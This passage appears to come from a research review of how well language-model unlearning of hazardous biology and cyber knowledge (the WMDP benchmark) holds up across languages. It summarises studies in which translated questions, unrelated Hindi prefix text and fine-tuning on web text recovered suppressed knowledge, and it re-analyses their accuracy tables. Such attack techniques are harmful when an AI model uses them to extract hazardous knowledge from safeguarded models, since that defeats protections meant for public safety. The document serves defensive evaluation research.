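Another test measured whether an outsider could tell which facts the model had been trained on from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. Before unlearning, the model assigned a higher probability to a fact it had learned than to a similar one it had never learned in 97% of comparisons. In the oracle the figure was 46%, close to chance. After NPO for the first goal it was 20%, so the model usually assigned lower probabilities to the unlearned facts than to facts it had never encountered. This is the same over-suppression as removal above 100%, and it adds to the risk, raised by Bronec and Helcl, that outsiders can infer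 what a model was made to unlearn.

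## What has been tested on hazardous biological and cyber knowledge

Most evidence about unlearning across languages comes from tests using facts about invented people and planted news. Only three studies appear to have tested models on translated questions about hazardous knowledge after unlearning, and all three used small open models.

Forgetting may spread further across languages with hazardous knowledge than it did with invented authors. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set for WMDP from papers in PubMed, a database of mostly English biomedical research. If a model also learned this material mainly from English text, unlearning it in English should carry over to other languages fairly well, as it did after Lu and Koehn taught a model false news only in English.

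### WMDP questions in eleven languages

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (November 2024) used RMU and another method, LLMU, to make Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology and cyber material in WMDP. Their version of LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary text. They then tested about 40 changes to the prompts. Some added solved questions from an unrelated subject, others reworded the question, and eleven translated the question and its answer options into other languages, including French and Telugu.

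Their main table gives only the most effective change for each model. Translation was the most effective in four of the eight combinations of model, method and subject. Accuracy in those four was, in per cent:

| Model, method and subject | Original model, in English | After unlearning, in English | After unlearning, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) |
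| Llama, LLMU, cyber | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 (Bengali) |

The Farsi result is the largest relative rise, 1,750% by the researchers' calculation, but the score of 17.8% is still below the 25% expected from guessing and far below the original model's 46.6%. The Hindi result for Llama, a rise of 1,150%, is more worrying because the score of 37.4% is well above chance.

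Doshi and Stickland also made the models unlearn biology in general, using Wikipedia articles. The most effective prompts then raised accuracy to roughly three or more times its level after unlearning. They concluded that models that had unlearned WMDP tended to be more robust.

### Missing answers and missing knowledge

A model that had lost the knowledge and guessed would score about 25% on a test with four options, so a score of 1% suggests that the model mostly did not answer. The selection procedure made this more likely. Doshi and Stickland looked for a version of each model that scored below 20%, which a model could hardly do without leaving questions unanswered. The exception was Zephyr with RMU, which Li and colleagues had already released.

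They also report accuracy on only the questions that each model answered, which makes it possible to separate missing answers from missing knowledge. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions and gets a fraction $c$ of those right, its raw score is $ac$. Counting every unanswered question as a random guess gives

$$\text{adjusted score} = ac + \frac{1-a}{4}$$

After LLMU, Llama's raw score on the English biology questions was 0.030, and it was right on 59.4% of those it answered. It therefore answered 0.030/0.594, or about 5%, and its adjusted score is 0.030 + 0.95/4, or about 27%. The same calculation for all four cases gives, in per cent:

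| Model, method and subject | Answered, English | Answered, translated | Adjusted score, English | Adjusted score, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 5 | 77 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Llama, LLMU, cyber | 2 | 38 | 25.5 | 33.3 |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 37 | 91 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 27 | 76 | 36.8 | 31.3 |

Translation made Zephyr answer more questions without making it more knowledgeable. When the scores are adjusted, the apparent doubling after RMU almost disappears, and the score after LLMU falls. After LLMU, however, Llama in Hindi and Farsi kept about two-fifths of the original model's English advantage over guessing, so a good deal of the knowledge was still available.

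The true share may be higher, because the table has no translated scores for the original models, and Llama probably did worse in Hindi than in English before any unlearning. If it had originally scored 45% in Hindi, an adjusted score of 43% would mean that unlearning had removed almost nothing. The table also shows only the best of about 40 results for each model, so it doesn't show the result for a typical language.

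LLMU also did a lot of damage to Llama's general ability. After Llama unlearned WMDP with this method, its accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 65.1% to 51.2%, and some hazardous knowledge was still accessible in Hindi.

### A follow-up with eight methods

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, June 2025) repeated the biology test on three model families and eight unlearning methods, again including translations among the altered prompts. It scored answers in the wrong format as random guesses, which avoids the problem in the earlier percentages. After RMU, Zephyr used the right format only 40% of the time and scored about 30% overall, close to the adjusted figure above.

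Seven of the eight methods held up against all the altered prompts. The exception, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had reduced Zephyr's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but accuracy rose to 57.3% when unrelated Hindi text preceded the original question. With the Hindi text present, simple classifiers could also read the right answers from the model's activations. ELM had evidently suppressed the knowledge only in certain contexts. Jang and colleagues suggest that the Hindi text may disrupt the token patterns that trigger the suppression, but they didn't test this.

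For the other seven, no prompt recovered the answers, but four of them also lowered the models' general ability, which may partly explain this result. The main results average over many kinds of rewording, so they are weak evidence about any particular language.

Even a model that resists altered prompts may still hold the hazardous knowledge. Doshi and Stickland further trained their unlearned models on ordinary web text not chosen for hazardous content. Zephyr's biology accuracy after RMU returned to 65.7% (originally 66.3%), and Llama's returned to 72.0% (originally 71.0%). The web text is unlikely to have retaught the models so much specialist biology, so most of it must have remained in the weights. Several unlearning methods therefore hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) found no family of methods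 that achieves true forgetting.

### Teaching a model to reason about what to refuse

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, proposed a method called targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU) in March 2026. For each item in the forget set, a stronger model writes out some reasoning about why the request is off limits, followed by a polite refusal that offers another topic. TRU trains the model to reproduce both, and adds a small amount of gradient difference:

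$$J_{\text{TRU}} = J_{\text{target}} + \alpha J_{\text{GD}}$$

Here $J_{\text{target}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the reasoning and refusal, $J_{\text{GD}}$ is the gradient difference objective, and $\alpha$ was 0.1. Liao and colleagues hoped that a model trained to reason about a topic would recognise that topic in any wording or language.

The unlearning method TRU was tested on Zephyr-7B. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, refusal and helpfulness, and the average of these ratings is the "unlearning quality". On WMDP's biology questions, TRU scored 7.01 in English. When GPT-4 translated the questions, the score was 0.24 lower in Spanish and 0.47 lower in Russian.

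The other methods scored far lower in English, but the score rewards a good refusal, so it isn't a measure of how much a model knows. Gradient difference scored 0 because the model produced gibberish, which gives nothing away. The paper's appendix also has standard accuracy figures, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Method | Unlearning quality, out of 10 | Biology accuracy on WMDP, % | General academic accuracy, % |
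|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 24.0 | 26.9 |
| NPO | 0.1 | 26.6 | 23.2 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 2.3 | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| RMU | 1.9 | 31.2 | 57.1 |
| TRU | 7.0 | 32.7 | 45.8 |

(The appendix appears to list the share of wrong answers on WMDP, so these accuracies are 100% minus its figures. The RMU result then matches the one that Li and colleagues reported.)

By this standard, TRU removed no more biology knowledge than RMU and did more harm to general ability, but it added a coherent refusal. Another experiment shows how strongly the unlearning quality score favours refusing. When Liao and colleagues left out the reasoning and trained the model only on refusals, the score rose to 8.99 even though the model began to refuse harmless questions.

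They appear to have scored the other methods only in English. Their evidence that those methods fail in Spanish is sample answers, which they interpret as the unwanted knowledge coming back, but the samples don't support this. After RMU, for instance, the model answered a Spanish question with an English passage about health agencies in New York.

The small drop in Spanish and Russian still shows that a learned refusal can carry over to two other languages. The judge looks for a relevant refusal, so a model can't earn a high score by failing to understand the question. But both languages have plenty of text, and refusals have been weakest in languages with little. TRU depends on the model recognising the subject of a question, and a mostly English model such as Zephyr may not do so in Telugu or Swahili. RMU's results in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* showed that Russian can still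 be a hard case for unlearning.

If TRU works mainly by teaching the model to refuse, harmful fine-tuning in one language might remove its protection in many, as it can with other refusals. Liao and colleagues retrained the model on 5 or 15 items from the forget set, and the score fell by less than half a point. That is a mild test compared with the 100 harmful examples that broke refusals in earlier experiments. They didn't report accuracy on the translated questions, which would show whether the model still had the knowledge.

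### Filtered training data and larger models

A developer could avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by removing hazardous text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that does this for text related to biological threats. A list of terms flags suspicious documents, and a small classifier then examines them. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. Li and colleagues point out that users of a filtered model could still restore hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning it.

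No one appears to have published a test of a filtered model in several languages. This matters because a filter can fail in a language its designers didn't consider. For example, a list of English terms would miss a paper in Russian, and a model that learned from the paper might then use what it learned to answer in English. The news that Lu and Koehn planted crossed between languages in this way.

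One could train two small models on the same multilingual text, but remove hazardous material from only the English part for one of them, and test both on the WMDP questions in every language. A third model, trained on text filtered in every language, would be close to a retain-only oracle (a model never trained on the data to be unlearned), which WMDP lacks.

There also appears to be no 2026 test of translated hazardous questions on a larger unlearned model. Lizzo and Heck included Mixtral and Llama 4 in their experiments, but tested knowledge about invented authors. Newer open models also have more hazardous knowledge to remove. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists WMDP biology scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four of them, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, compared with 66% to 71% for the models in Doshi and Stickland's test before unlearning. Better multilingual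 models might share knowledge more readily between languages, which could help unlearning spread or give an attacker more ways to recover the knowledge that remains.

Safety testing in several languages is becoming more common, but not for unlearning. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government AI safety institutes translated tests of AI agents into eight languages, including Telugu and Swahili. The tests cover how agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats, so they can't measure whether a model retains knowledge it was meant to unlearn.

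### Why a right answer is weak evidence of practical help

All three translation studies relied on WMDP's proxy questions. Li and colleagues tested whether these are a good proxy by using 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is reasonable evidence that scores on the public questions reflect more sensitive knowledge, at least in English.

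Higher accuracy on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP doesn't show that the model's knowledge would help an attacker. The model only has to pick the right answer from a list, whereas an attacker has to obtain it without the options and know whether to trust it. A real attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise states that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions doesn't by itself demonstrate an operational capability.

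Knowledge and practical ability can also change separately. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model showed more theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity than its predecessor, but that testers found no change in risk when they ran practical hacking exercises. This is a result for one 2025 model, so it isn't evidence that current models lack such skills.

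Tests of written answers come closer to actual misuse than multiple-choice tests do. The developers of the open model Apertus examined its answers to weapons-related requests, including answers from versions with refusals removed. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), those versions produced realistic-looking instructions, but none of the examples was sufficient on its own or added anything to what was already on the web. The model refused less often in the one low-resource language tested, but in the developers' judgement it had little dangerous knowledge to reveal. A more capable model with the same gap in refusals could pose a much greater risk, and a multiple-choice score wouldn't distinguish between the two models.
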